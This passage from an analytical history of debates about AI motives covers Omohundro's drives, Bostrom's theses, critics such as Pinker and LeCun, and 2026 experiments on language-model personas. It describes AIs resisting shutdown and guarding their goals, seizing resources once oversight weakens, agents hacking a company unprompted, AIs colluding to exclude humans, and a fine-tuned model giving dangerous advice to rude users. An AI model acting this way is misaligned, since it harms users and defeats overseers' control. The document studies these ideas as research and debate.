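Omohundro said the robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", but this only describes the result. His argument doesn't depend on the robot feeling fear or greed. In 1996 Vucinic and de Vries had also expected every intelligent being to look after itself, but they thought survival was the purpose and everything else a means to it. Omohundro instead treated survival as a means to whatever goal the system already had. Yudkowsky's warning largely doesn't apply to this claim, because it starts from a goal and an ability to foresee what would interfere with that goal, rather than from intelligence alone.

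Omohundro did rely on human behaviour when he argued that nobody could stop such machines from improving themselves. He called self-improvement a force of nature and pointed to the $8 billion people spend on it. But people buy self-improvement books and courses for human reasons, so the figure is not evidence about machines. His better argument concerned a machine that engineers had made to feel something like nausea whenever it thought of editing its own code. He expected it to treat the nausea as another problem to solve, perhaps by building a second machine to do the editing.

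The nausea resembles the restraint that the Power escaped in Yudkowsky's 1996 account, except that this machine doesn't resent it. The argument that the machine would get around the nausea works if improvement would serve another of its goals and the nausea applies to only one way of improving. A machine that valued staying as it was, whatever the method of change, would have no reason to look for another way to improve.

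Omohundro also expected self-improving machines to become more rational. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, for example, will keep paying to travel in a circle. Rivals in markets and in nature exploit only the weaknesses they have found, but a machine that studied its own design could look for all of them. It would end up like the agent in an economics textbook, which maximizes a single measure of value called a utility function. Bostrom later pointed out that removing inconsistencies uses resources, and that an agent loses little by keeping them if it expects to meet nobody clever enough to exploit them.

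*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), published on Omohundro's Self-Aware Systems site, describes what self-protection might involve for a machine. The machine would guard its utility function above all. It would also keep several copies of its data with error checks, store them in different places because damage is usually local, and learn to detect deception.

There are exceptions, and Omohundro credited the most interesting one to Carl Shulman, who later took part in the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. A machine in conflict with others might deliberately give itself a desire for revenge and let them see it, because a threat is more convincing from someone who wants to carry it out. When Yudkowsky compared reasoned retaliation with a reflex in 2001, he did not mention that a reflex might prevent an attack if everybody knew about it. The reflex would still punish some people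 by mistake, so it would be worth having only if it deterred enough attackers.

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) raises the more basic objection that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the set of moves its designers gave it to search, so more computing power will never lead it to pursue that goal by acting outside the game. This is right about a program that can output only legal moves, since it has no way to represent its own plug. But Omohundro had defined an intelligent system as one that pursues a goal by acting in the world, so the plug was already among the things his robot could act on. Whether the objection applies to a real system depends on how much of the world that system can model and act on.

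### Evolved desires and textbook agents

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias, about whether one self-improving AI could quickly outgrow everybody else. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, later collected the posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Most concern how fast AI would improve, but a few discuss the machines' motives.

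Hanson still regarded selection as the best guide, as he had in 1998. In a post of 5 December called "Evolved Desires", he distinguished a future under a single power from one with many competitors, and applied selection only to the competitors. This meets Clemmensen's earlier objection that selection needs a population. On risk, he wrote that selection favours creatures that value success at each step logarithmically, so every doubling counts the same.

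An example with invented numbers shows why. In each period, a whole lineage can either grow by half or take a gamble with an equal chance of quadrupling or shrinking to a quarter of its size. The gamble has the higher average multiplier, 2.125 against 1.5. But after ten periods the cautious lineage is about 58 times its original size, while a gambling lineage with five wins and five losses is back to its original size. The gambling lineage comes out ahead only if it wins at least seven times, which happens about 17% of the time, and its chances of coming out ahead get worse as the number of periods grows. If each member gambled separately, wins and losses would average out and a large lineage would do well. Hanson therefore expected creatures to dread disasters that strike all their relatives at once much more than individual accidents.

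Shulman disagreed, arguing that a lineage that cares about its final share of the available resources should value a 1% chance of taking everything as highly as an even split among a hundred lineages. He and Hanson never settled this, but a comment by Yudkowsky is more relevant to motives. He noted that a creature that values every doubling of its population equally may make the same choices along the way as one that wants the largest possible final population. Selection acts only on behaviour, so it can make self-protection common without determining whether anybody values survival for its own sake.

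Yudkowsky also complained about the agents in Hanson's economic models, which he called "little black boxes" that behaved like people but cost less. Hanson was puzzled, because economists usually hear that their agents are too unlike people. Their standard agent is selfish, lives forever and makes no mistakes, and he wrote that economists usually can't tell whether the agents in their models are AIs or humans. Yudkowsky granted that AIs would resemble such agents more closely than people do, but he thought the models left out an AI's ability to enlarge and redesign its own brain. Hanson answered that economists already had models of how products improve, and that a mind's parts could be products too.

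Hanson and Yudkowsky drew opposite conclusions about human safety. Hanson expected future minds to enforce some property rights to keep the peace among themselves, which would leave even unproductive humans a tiny fraction of an enormous income. Yudkowsky feared a society of AIs as well as a single AI. He thought AIs that could monitor all their dealings at once and read their advisers' source code would have "no trouble coordinating to cut the legacy humans out".

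Hanson's forecast depends on AIs worrying that a breach of human property rights would endanger their own. People often have that worry because they can't read one another's minds, and someone who robs one group may rob another. AIs that could inspect one another could more easily agree on a rule that protected only AIs. Protection for humans would therefore weaken as AIs came closer to the well-informed agents of the textbooks.

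In an 11 December summary of his position, Yudkowsky qualified Omohundro's account of goals. He expected a carelessly built AI to make haphazard improvements at first, some of which might shift its values. Its values would freeze later, once it could change itself reliably. An AI may have a reason to protect its goals well before it has the skill to do so, so the goals it ends up protecting might not be the ones its makers gave it.

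### Bostrom's two theses

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) generalized arguments that people on the lists had made case by case. He began with a section on avoiding anthropomorphism that compared the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. Their personalities seem very different, but their brains would look almost the same side by side. Like Corbin in 2001, he expected an evolved alien to have some familiar motives, but thought an AI need not have any of them.

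Bostrom thought it would be easier to build an AI whose only goal was to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay than one with human values. The sand goal is shorter to state, but Hibbard's smiles had shown that engineers can fail to install a goal that takes one line to write. The machine would also still have to learn what its makers meant by a grain.

According to the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can in principle go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allowed for some exceptions, since a very simple machine may have no room for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which minds are possible, so it doesn't imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligence whatever goal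 they liked, or that all goals are equally likely.

The instrumental convergence thesis is Bostrom's version of Omohundro's claim. He argued that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain intermediate aims, because these raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. He discussed preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. Nobody would say that most people have a drive to file their tax returns, for example, even though they do it to avoid trouble.

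Each aim has exceptions. Software may let a copy replace it, as Yudkowsky had noted in 2001. An agent might change its goals to win the trust of others or to save memory, and people who decide to have a child often expect to acquire a new final goal. Intelligence also has drawbacks. A sea squirt larva, for example, digests part of its own brain after attaching itself to a rock. An agent that arrives late may find that others have already taken the resources.

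A modest goal is less of a safeguard than it seems. A machine with the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check its count, and then to check those checks, as long as this had no downside and no other action served its goal better.

An agent's final goal often makes no difference to whether it should gather resources first. Suppose an agent has a 0.1 chance of success if it acts now and a 0.5 chance if it gathers resources first. If success is worth *V*, acting now has an expected value of 0.1*V* and gathering first has an expected value of 0.5*V*. Gathering first is five times better whether *V* is the value of curing patients, playing chess or counting grains of sand.

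Now suppose that somebody stops nine out of ten attempts to gather resources, and that an agent whose attempt fails achieves nothing. Gathering first then succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, half the 0.1 chance of acting now, so the convergence disappears even though nobody's goal has changed. Gathering is the better choice only for an agent that expects more than one in five of its attempts to gather resources to succeed. The result also depends on the penalty for failure. If the agent could still make its original attempt after failing to gather resources, its chance would be 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.14, and gathering would again be the better choice.

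Predicting that a machine will seek resources requires facts about its situation, including who can stop it and what happens if they do. The machine must also have a goal that gathering resources doesn't set back. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the counterexample of an agent whose goal is to use as few resources as possible.

The same figures apply to Hall and Brin's hope that AIs would behave well out of self-interest. An agent that expects people to stop it nine times in ten will leave other people's resources alone. If it becomes capable enough to expect this only seven times in ten, gathering those resources is worth 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and it will start to take them. Bostrom warns in his conclusion that the behaviour of an agent that cooperates only for such reasons could "instantly take a sinister turn" when its situation changes.

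### Does reason limit what a mind can want?

Many philosophers think that intelligence involves more than skill at getting what one wants. On their view, a mind that reasoned well enough would see that some goals are irrational or wrong and give them up, so its goals would not be independent of its intelligence. Yudkowsky had relied on a similar idea when he expected every Power to discover the same ethics.

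Bostrom took an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man with a normal concern for his own future except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday, although he minds the pain as much as anyone when Tuesday arrives. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom replied that it might well be, but that the man could still be intelligent, and even a superb planner. Similarly, moral truths might move anyone who fully grasped them, but an agent could lack the faculty for grasping them and still be very good at predicting and planning.

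David Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate action without a desire would support the thesis, but Bostrom did not want to depend on it. He argued that even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have desires strong enough to override them, or might become highly intelligent without forming those beliefs.

Yudkowsky later stated the orthogonality thesis in a stronger form than necessary. When he asked the economist Bryan Caplan which of his premises Caplan denied, he included in the thesis the claim that "moral internalism is false". Internalism is the view that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be right without feeling some motivation to do it. Bostrom's version of the thesis could be true even if internalism is true. Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" and found the other statements too full of jargon to judge.

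Bostrom's narrow definition of intelligence protects the thesis, but it leaves open whether engineers can in practice build great skill at planning without also building whatever makes people responsive to reasons. Indifference to Tuesdays makes no predictions that could turn out false, which weakens the possible objection that a mind able to discard arbitrary theories would discard arbitrary goals by the same method. Yudkowsky's 1998 argument about truths and lies has the same weakness.

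### Borrowings and resemblances

Citations and acknowledgments document part of the route from the lists to the papers. Bostrom quoted Yudkowsky's passage about the bug-eyed monster and called Omohundro's two papers on drives "pioneering". He also suggested that software minds able to swap memories and skills might be less like a society of persons than a "functional soup", citing a 1997 work by Chislenko, the computer scientist whom Goertzel knew from the extropian circle. Yudkowsky thanked Hanson, Goertzel, Hibbard, Bostrom and the SL4 subscriber Michael Wilson, among others, for comments on his chapter. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky cited Omohundro for the claim that self-modifying AIs tend to become utility maximizers.

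The quarrel with Hibbard also appeared in print. Yudkowsky told Hibbard that the chapter singled him out, rather than other researchers who had made similar mistakes, because Hibbard had published his remark. In a later edition, Yudkowsky added a note directing readers to both sides of the exchange.

Beard and Hobson (2024), in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, credit a group of transhumanists who feared uncontrolled AI with first turning scattered worries about human extinction into a field of research. Newcomers to that field could easily have missed the older discussion. Yudkowsky wrote in his chapter that, as of January 2006, he knew of no major works to cite on the global risks of AI. People had been arguing on a mailing list for a decade about what such machines would want, but their posts did not count as major works.

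Other similarities are weaker evidence of influence. The message that Yudkowsky quoted in December 1996 contains much of the orthogonality thesis, and Sullivan defended the same idea the next day, but Bostrom cited neither. Anyone who had read Hume could have reached the idea independently. Omohundro's account of self-protection resembles the survival subgoal in *Creating Friendly AI*. He may have known the book, but in his talk he thanked Shulman for prompting additions to the paper and took his argument about rationality from John von Neumann and later economists. Many people could also have worked out on their own that an agent that wants something has a reason to survive to get it.

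The hardest case to judge is Bostrom's list of ways to predict what a superintelligence will want. The list covers the goals its designers are able to give it, the motives it inherits if it began as a copy of a human brain, and the aims that would serve almost any goal. Bostrom had used the first approach himself in the discussion of September 1998. The second is very close to the legacy motivations that Hanson had described on the same mailing list that July. Bostrom may well have met the idea there, but his footnote cites only his own later work on brain emulation with Sandberg. His list omits selection effects, the other half of Hanson's method. He treated competition among superintelligences mainly as a complication that nobody yet understood, and developed his argument most fully for a single superintelligence without rivals, the case that Clemmensen had insisted on and Hanson had doubted.

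## 2007 to 2026: critics and historians of these communities

Most people who had argued about machine motives belonged to the same small circles. From 2007, outsiders and a few dissenting insiders began to ask why those circles expected godlike machines. Their explanations included religion, male psychology and the history of eugenics. A correct explanation of this kind doesn't by itself make a forecast wrong, but it can show that a step in an argument has no other support.

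### Gods in engineering terms

Dale Carrico, who taught rhetoric at Berkeley, was one of transhumanism's harshest critics and also a fellow of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank with close ties to the movement. Carrico (2007), in *A Superlative Schema of Critiques of Transcendentalized Technology*, argued that futurists had made three attributes of God sound achievable by recasting omniscience as superintelligence, omnipotence as "superlongevity" and perfect benevolence as "superabundance". He compared this to the way a child copes with an unimaginable God by picturing an old man with a long beard. He saw a "deep fear of finitude and contingency" behind this thinking. In a summary for IEET that November, he added that the same ideals shape mainstream talk about technology, though only marginal subcultures believe in them literally.

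Fear of death may well have drawn people to a list that discussed cryonics, but it explains Yudkowsky's 2004 forecast less well, since the prospect of a machine turning the Earth into smiley faces isn't comforting. Carrico also thought the ideal behind superintelligence was logically incoherent, because theologians have never reconciled the power to do anything with advance knowledge of everything. That objection counts against the nearly all-knowing Powers of 1996, but not against Omohundro's chess robot, which only has to predict that it can't play chess while unplugged.

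Carrico's complaint was political. He thought people waiting for a superintelligence were neglecting the shared work of building knowledge, healthcare and common wealth, and he wrote that his critique was "not finally a critique about technology". Someone could agree with him and still want to know what a powerful machine would do.

### Alpha males and elephants

The psychologist Steven Pinker (2015) wrote in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* that stories of AI disaster "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He defined intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and called the goals "extraneous to the intelligence itself". He argued that despots want power because natural selection shaped "testosterone-sensitive circuits" in one species of primate. He found it telling that so few forecasters imagined AI developing "along female lines",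 able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate anyone.

The deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a similar case in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), an article for Scientific American's blog network. They argued that AI systems never went through natural selection and so never needed a survival instinct. They also noted that, among other intelligent animals, female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear hierarchies while the males fight for dominance, and orangutans live mostly alone.

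One intelligent animal that doesn't seek dominance is enough to refute the claim that intelligence always brings a desire for dominance. But Yudkowsky had already rejected that claim in 2001, for much the same evolutionary reasons, and Pinker's remark about goals comes close to stating the orthogonality thesis. Pinker's alternative is also modeled on humans. Women's reluctance to kill innocents evolved just as men's aggression did, so a machine built without the aggression would not automatically have the reluctance.

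The charge of projection fits some people in this history, such as Leitl, who reasoned about what he would do in the AI's place, and Vinge, who asked readers to imagine themselves as prisoners. It doesn't fit the argument that resources and continued operation are useful for almost any goal. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) set out the current version of that argument in *The Problem*, a statement by a group that includes Yudkowsky. Without assuming that a machine would enjoy ruling, they argue that AI will not stop at the human level, that a superintelligence will very probably pursue goals, that these will very probably be the wrong ones, and that building it would then be lethal.

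Pinker had considered a machine that commandeers energy for one goal and tramples on human safety. He replied that this could happen only if AI arrived faster than engineers could design precautions, and he expected "humans wielding the screwdriver at every stage". This argument is better than the one about alpha males and independent of it, but it requires progress to be slow and faults to show up while the machine is still weak enough to fix. LeCun and Zador likewise assumed that intelligence would serve "whatever goals we set for it", an assumption Hibbard and Yudkowsky had argued over in the case of the smiles.

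The argument about resources has critics inside the community too. In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, posted on LessWrong, Arepo (2026) objected that its definition has always been murky and that sweeping predictions made before any evidence exists have a poor record. The first objection applies fairly to Bostrom's wording, which refers to "many" agents and a "wide range" of goals without saying how many or how wide. It is weaker against a claim about one specified system, where one can put numbers on both the chance of success and the chance of being stopped.

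### The quarrel in late 2026

On 20 September 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, partly because, he wrote, such contests "engage the psychology of dominance". He stood by his claim that most doom scenarios, beginning with the paperclip maximizer, are "preposterous".

Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026) first answers Pinker's objection about ability. Pinker held that intelligence is not a single quantity that can be extended from animals to people to an all-knowing machine, since every system solves some problems better than others and has to learn about the world by observation. Alexander said he needed only the ordinary observation that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, and the expectation that later models will be more intelligent still. In 2022,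 when models failed to add one trophy to two, Pinker had guessed that larger models would continue to fail in such ways. GPT-4 overcame these failures, and by the autumn of 2026 an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

A machine's intelligence doesn't determine what it will want, as the premises of both Pinker and Alexander imply. But Pinker's 2015 case for safeguards depended on progress being "hype-defyingly slow", and Alexander's examples undermine that assumption.

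Pinker (2026) replied at much greater length on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* He opened with a passage from "AI 2027", a forecast that Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons because it finds people "too much of an impediment". The scenario is very specific, and Pinker presented it as self-evidently far-fetched. Whatever its probability, though, the AI kills people because they are in the way, not because it is an alpha male. Four days later, the notes to Shermer's podcast with Pinker, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026), still included the question "Does greater intelligence come with a desire for power?"

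LeCun's position has moved in a similar direction. In July 2026 some of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to. Forlini (2026) asked him about it in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said, and he blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. He may be right about who was at fault, but Yudkowsky's traffic controller was also doing its job when it ran over pedestrians, so his explanation gives no reassurance about machines that lack a drive to dominate.

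LeCun told an audience in Seoul on 12 October that an AI takeover is only science fiction, according to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). He argued that present systems are not clever enough to control humanity, and that AI advances gradually in many fields, so no all-powerful machine will suddenly appear. The first reason is temporary by his own account, since he said in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that he had no doubt machines would one day match humans in every domain. His argument therefore depends on gradual progress, as Hall's did in 2007.

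### Family trees

Other critics wrote histories. *Extropia's Children, Chapter 1* (Evans) begins with "a teenage supergenius" who joined a mailing list in the nineties. The series traces the consequences through Bitcoin, several cult-like groups, fears about AI, and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its members' money and careers. *Extropia's Children Redux* (Evans, 2023) adds the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its effects on effective altruism. The evidence is biographical, and citations and acknowledgments from 2008 to 2014 confirm part of the lineage. But the series gives too little room to people like Hanson and Moravec because it starts from one teenager, and a history of these ideas cannot establish whether a chess robot would resist being unplugged.

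Duncan (2026) gives a better reason to care about the past in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, a software engineer's account of abusive experiments, race science and salvation stories among the rationalists, the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's later writing. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, writing that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Duncan argues that the community's history matters because its alumni are asking for the public's trust. This is right when readers can't check a warning for themselves, because they then have to rely on the judgment of those who give it, and past bad judgment is evidence about that. The history stops being relevant once someone sets out an argument whose steps readers can test.

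*Whose Safety?* (2026), by Silva and Serena Oduro, builds on two academic studies. In 2023 Ahmed and colleagues described AI safety as an "epistemic community" that developed mostly outside universities. Its members share a concern with catastrophe, a set of methods, a vocabulary and overlapping sources of funding. This affects how much weight their agreement deserves. If ten researchers learned an argument from the same paper, their endorsements add little to the paper itself. Ahmed and colleagues also pointed out that what counts as a catastrophe depends on who defines it, which is a question about values that no theory of machine motives can answer.

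In 2024 Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres grouped transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism under the acronym TESCREAL, and linked the bundle to the eugenics movement through its ideas about IQ. They also argued that, like Christianity, it combines a promise of paradise with a threat of apocalypse, and that the threat drives its members to build the dangerous machine first. The last point describes Yudkowsky in 1999 quite well, since he saw the danger and continued anyway.

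Silva and Oduro tested a related claim about what the field studies by using language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety research grew from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total, but only 8 of its 2,182 papers mentioned race, and none made it central. Part of this gap follows from their definitions, which allowed each paper only one main class and placed discrimination under ethics and misalignment under safety. Of the 254 papers that focused on race, only 3 described racial harm in the language of safety, a result that depends less on those definitions. The figures are good evidence about the field's priorities, but they are no evidence either way about whether a machine with a badly chosen goal would harm people.

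The strongest reply to the TESCREAL account is that the bundle contains both sides of the dispute. More and Yudkowsky belonged to the same mailing list and now disagree about whether building superintelligence would save everyone or kill everyone. A common ideology can explain why they both found the question important, but not why they reached opposite answers. Many AI researchers are also worried. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. The survey doesn't show how they came to think so, and some may have picked it up from the community that Ahmed and colleagues describe.

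The link to IQ is the part of the genealogy most likely to affect an argument about superintelligence, because forecasts assume that minds can be more or less intelligent overall. But Pinker attacks the same assumption without mentioning eugenics, and his version is easier to test, by checking whether abilities rise together from one model to the next. Alexander says they do, since the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts.

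Ball contradicts this account of origins in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calling the destruction of humanity by AI a story that the AI industry itself has imposed. Alexander answered that the heads of these companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies. The old mailing lists support Alexander on the dates, though companies can profit from a fear they didn't invent.

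### What the accusation did

The accusation of anthropomorphism sometimes improved an argument, as when it led Lorrey to look for a cause of the machine's motives. In other cases, such as Corbin's reply to Sullivan, it ended the discussion too early.

The community's vocabulary also helped to mark who belonged. In the comments on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, on the Alignment Forum, an admirer of Pinker's books was "surprised and saddened" that after years of debate he showed no familiarity with "instrumental convergence and corrigibility" (the second term means a machine's willingness to accept correction). The complaint has substance, because instrumental convergence answers Pinker's point about a lust for domination. But someone who hears only the term learns that he is an outsider without learning why he is wrong. Another commenter saw this problem and asked for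 good introductions for someone like Pinker.

Outsiders' accusations had similar effects. Pinker's letter quotes Alexander's complaint that Pinker had spread the view that "we're only scared of AI because we're male". Pinker denied attacking anybody personally, and Alexander called his public writing on the subject "dishonorable". Carrico had been in such a dispute nearly twenty years earlier. In *Superlative Church* (2007), a post on his blog, he complained that the transhumanist Giulio Prisco had responded to his doubts about the forecasts by talking of defamation. Prisco replied that his comment was "just a remark about your lack of manners". Even a sympathetic critic at The New Atlantis thought Carrico's favourite label, "Robot Cultists", made him sound "as insular as his targets".

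Quarrels like these are hard to avoid when a criticism is about the other person's mind, as "you are projecting" is, because people tend to defend their minds before their arguments. Critics can make the same point by asking what would give the machine a particular motive, which is a question the other side can answer.

### The veterans

In 2023 Hanson returned to Moravec's image in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*. He wrote that recent progress had set off our "primal instinctive fears" of strangers, and that these fears were misdirected because AIs will be "literally our descendants". His argument runs as follows:

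1. A person's "genes", in the sense that matters, are whatever parts of the person shape the behaviour of descendants.
2. For at least ten thousand years, most human genes in this sense have been cultural.
3. People are now giving AIs tendencies to value things like laughter, friendship, law and liberty.
4. AIs will pass these on to the AIs they build, so AIs carry our genes.
5. Natural selection favours creatures that favour their descendants, however strange, so fighting AIs would be an evolutionary mistake.

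This goes beyond Hanson's legacy motivations of 1998, because the third step gives a way for human motives to get into a machine that nobody copied from a brain. The argument then depends on whether AIs come to hold these values or only learn to describe them. The fifth step is weaker, because the fact that selection favours something is not a reason for anyone to want it. People who use contraception are not making a mistake by their own standards. Hanson also wants AIs to be free to adapt and to choose what they become, which is hard to reconcile with their inheriting human values. If each generation of AIs kept 95% of the values it received, only about 36% of the original values would remain after twenty generations.

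He compared AIs to people who might one day settle in space. He argued that nobody should forbid these people to leave Earth for fear that their descendants will eventually outnumber ours, since there are no space people yet to be rivals. But settlers would leave with human sympathies, and the dispute is about whether AIs will have them.

People still use the phrase "mind children" for uploads as well as designed minds. Spinney reports that the host of a recent Silicon Valley dinner told guests from the AI industry that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically, because people could upload themselves instead.

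Mindplex, whose reporter is a declared transhumanist, covered the January 2026 debate between More, Sandberg, Vita-More and Yudkowsky. It reported that More stressed the danger of *not* building advanced AI, since everyone alive is dying of old age and AI might prevent that. The old analogies also returned in the argument that AIs treated as slaves will find ways to free themselves, so people should meet them halfway through trade and mutual concessions. Ramonsky had said much the same about slaves in 2002, and the old objections to both analogies still apply.

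Yudkowsky repeated that an AI could kill people without hating them. He proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb data centres in countries that broke it, and said he would count a conventional war as a success if humanity survived. Others preferred several layers of imperfect safeguards to demanding perfect safety. "We've known each other for decades," Vita-More said to the other three. "We're not aligned." People can live with disagreement, as these four have, but they are also roughly equal in power and share a great deal of human nature.

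Yudkowsky now regards Friendly AI as a failed project. He has argued that engineers cannot see inside large language models well enough to know why they behave as they do, and that this makes aligning them nearly impossible. His 2001 case against human analogies had assumed that programmers would know which motives they had put into a machine.

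## 2022 to 2026: machines trained on human writing

Engineers train a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, in two stages rather than writing out its motives. In the first, pre-training, they show a neural network an enormous amount of text, most of it by people, and adjust the network until it predicts well how each text continues. In the second, post-training, they adjust it on conversations between a user and an AI assistant so that it gives more helpful answers and fewer harmful ones.

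In the earlier debates, a seed AI was supposed to start with only the motives its programmers gave it. A language model is trained to predict text that people wrote while jealous, loyal, frightened or bored, and representing what those people wanted helps it predict their next words. Human motives can therefore affect its behaviour even if no programmer chose to include them.

### How prediction produces characters

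*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) uses a story to explain what prediction requires. In the story, which a Claude model completed after pre-training alone, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior job. David secretly wants the job himself, so he gives her a lukewarm reference. To predict what David will do, a model has to keep track of what he wants, what he is hiding and how ambition affects the way people treat their friends.

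Researchers call such a character a persona, which *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines as the traits, values and style that persist across everything a speaker writes. Somebody may write formally at work and casually to friends but have the same values in both settings, and a model that has inferred those values can predict the next message more easily.

Marks and colleagues, who work for Claude's maker, Anthropic, argue that post-training selects and refines one persona, "the Assistant", so users deal with something like a character in a story that the model is writing. The idea goes back at least to essays from 2022, and it explains some odd behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has written about "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar, and a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer. No engineer would have rewarded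 the claim about the blazer, so the model was probably imitating human characters, and the claim tells us little about its motives.

*Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could detect emotional content in a network's internal activity as well before post-training as after it. This suggests that models pick up emotional concepts from human writing before post-training begins. But a model needs some way to represent fear to follow a ghost story, so the result doesn't show that the model is ever afraid.

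Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that a complicated trait such as anger needs many parts that work together, and that an AI will lack the trait unless something assembles those parts. Training on human writing can assemble at least a working imitation, so the lack of an evolutionary history is no longer a good reason to expect that a machine won't behave angrily. The rest of the argument still holds. Intelligence alone doesn't supply motives, anyone who predicts a human trait has to say what would cause it, and continuing to run would help a machine achieve even an entirely inhuman goal.

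### An assistant that hits back

Yudkowsky conceded in 2001 that an AI punched in the nose might get the idea of hitting back from human literature. *Story Imprinting* (Cocola, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) tested a verbal version of this.

They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, by training it further on 6,000 short stories with only human characters. In each story, one person helps another with an everyday problem, such as planning a trip. Both people stay polite in most of the stories, but in 100 of them the person asking for help becomes abusive, and the helper keeps a friendly tone while starting to give subtly harmful advice. Another AI then played users who asked the fine-tuned model for advice in 12 new situations. The user stayed polite in 720 conversations and insulted the model halfway through in another 720.

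| Extra training | Harmful advice, polite user | Harmful advice, rude user |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.3% |
| 6,000 polite stories | 0% | 0.9% |
| 5,900 polite stories, 100 with retaliation | 0% | 16% |

In a conversation about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, a fine-tuned model gave safe advice until the user was rude, then recommended bypassing the breaker.

Yudkowsky had expected an AI that copied retaliation to do it badly, perhaps by bursting into tears. This model did it competently, on subjects that the stories had not covered. But the first row of the table counts against the human comparison, because many human advisers would react worse to an insult than GPT-4.1 did before researchers trained it on the stories. Until then it almost never retaliated, though its training data presumably included countless accounts of people hitting back.

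The 16% isn't good evidence of resentment either. In another experiment, Cocola and colleagues trained Kimi-K2.6 on stories in which helpful characters start talking about bees when told not to do something, and on stories in which dismissive characters talk about crows instead. They also swapped the animals to check that neither was easier to learn. The model picked up the helpful characters' habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' habit about 10%. When it was instructed to be dismissive, the pattern reversed. These habits have nothing to do with resentment, so a tendency to copy similar characters could also explain the sabotage. Resentment would predict further behavior, such as treating people better after an apology, or taking kinds of revenge that appeared in none of the stories.

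A third experiment came closer to finding a motive. It trained Kimi-K2.6 on 4,000 stories in which helpers give good advice about spreadsheets, but their body language suggests that they dislike the work and prefer comforting people. The trained model chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional support task 16% of the time, compared with 66% when the body language suggested the opposite and 43% when it suggested no preference. The preference also spread to logic puzzles, which the stories never mentioned. No character had stated a preference for the model to repeat, so it must have picked up the attitude and applied it to new choices, which is a large part of what people mean by having a preference. A harder test would be whether the model would give up anything to avoid spreadsheets.

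Engineers could not easily have foreseen some of these effects. In otherwise identical stories, GPT-4.1 adopted a habit 49.6% of the time when the character owned items from an elite university, such as a cup or a diploma, and 21.7% of the time when the items came from a less prestigious one. Nobody had trained it to identify with any university. But the experiments used concentrated doses of artificial stories. When the researchers mixed the stories with text like that used in pre-training, the effect on a model without post-training was much weaker.

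The results also don't fully fit the persona account. A story about two strangers is not evidence about who the Assistant is, and no familiar type of person talks about bees when told not to do something. Cocola and colleagues suggest the model may instead be matching patterns between similar situations.

Marks and colleagues think a persona could still come to act resentfully, and their argument resembles the old comparison with slavery. A model that represents the Assistant as humanlike may also represent it as deserving moral consideration. If the Assistant believes that people make it do menial work without its consent, the model may predict that the Assistant will resent this and sabotage its developer. Marks and colleagues therefore recommend treating the Assistant as if it had moral status, whether or not it does.

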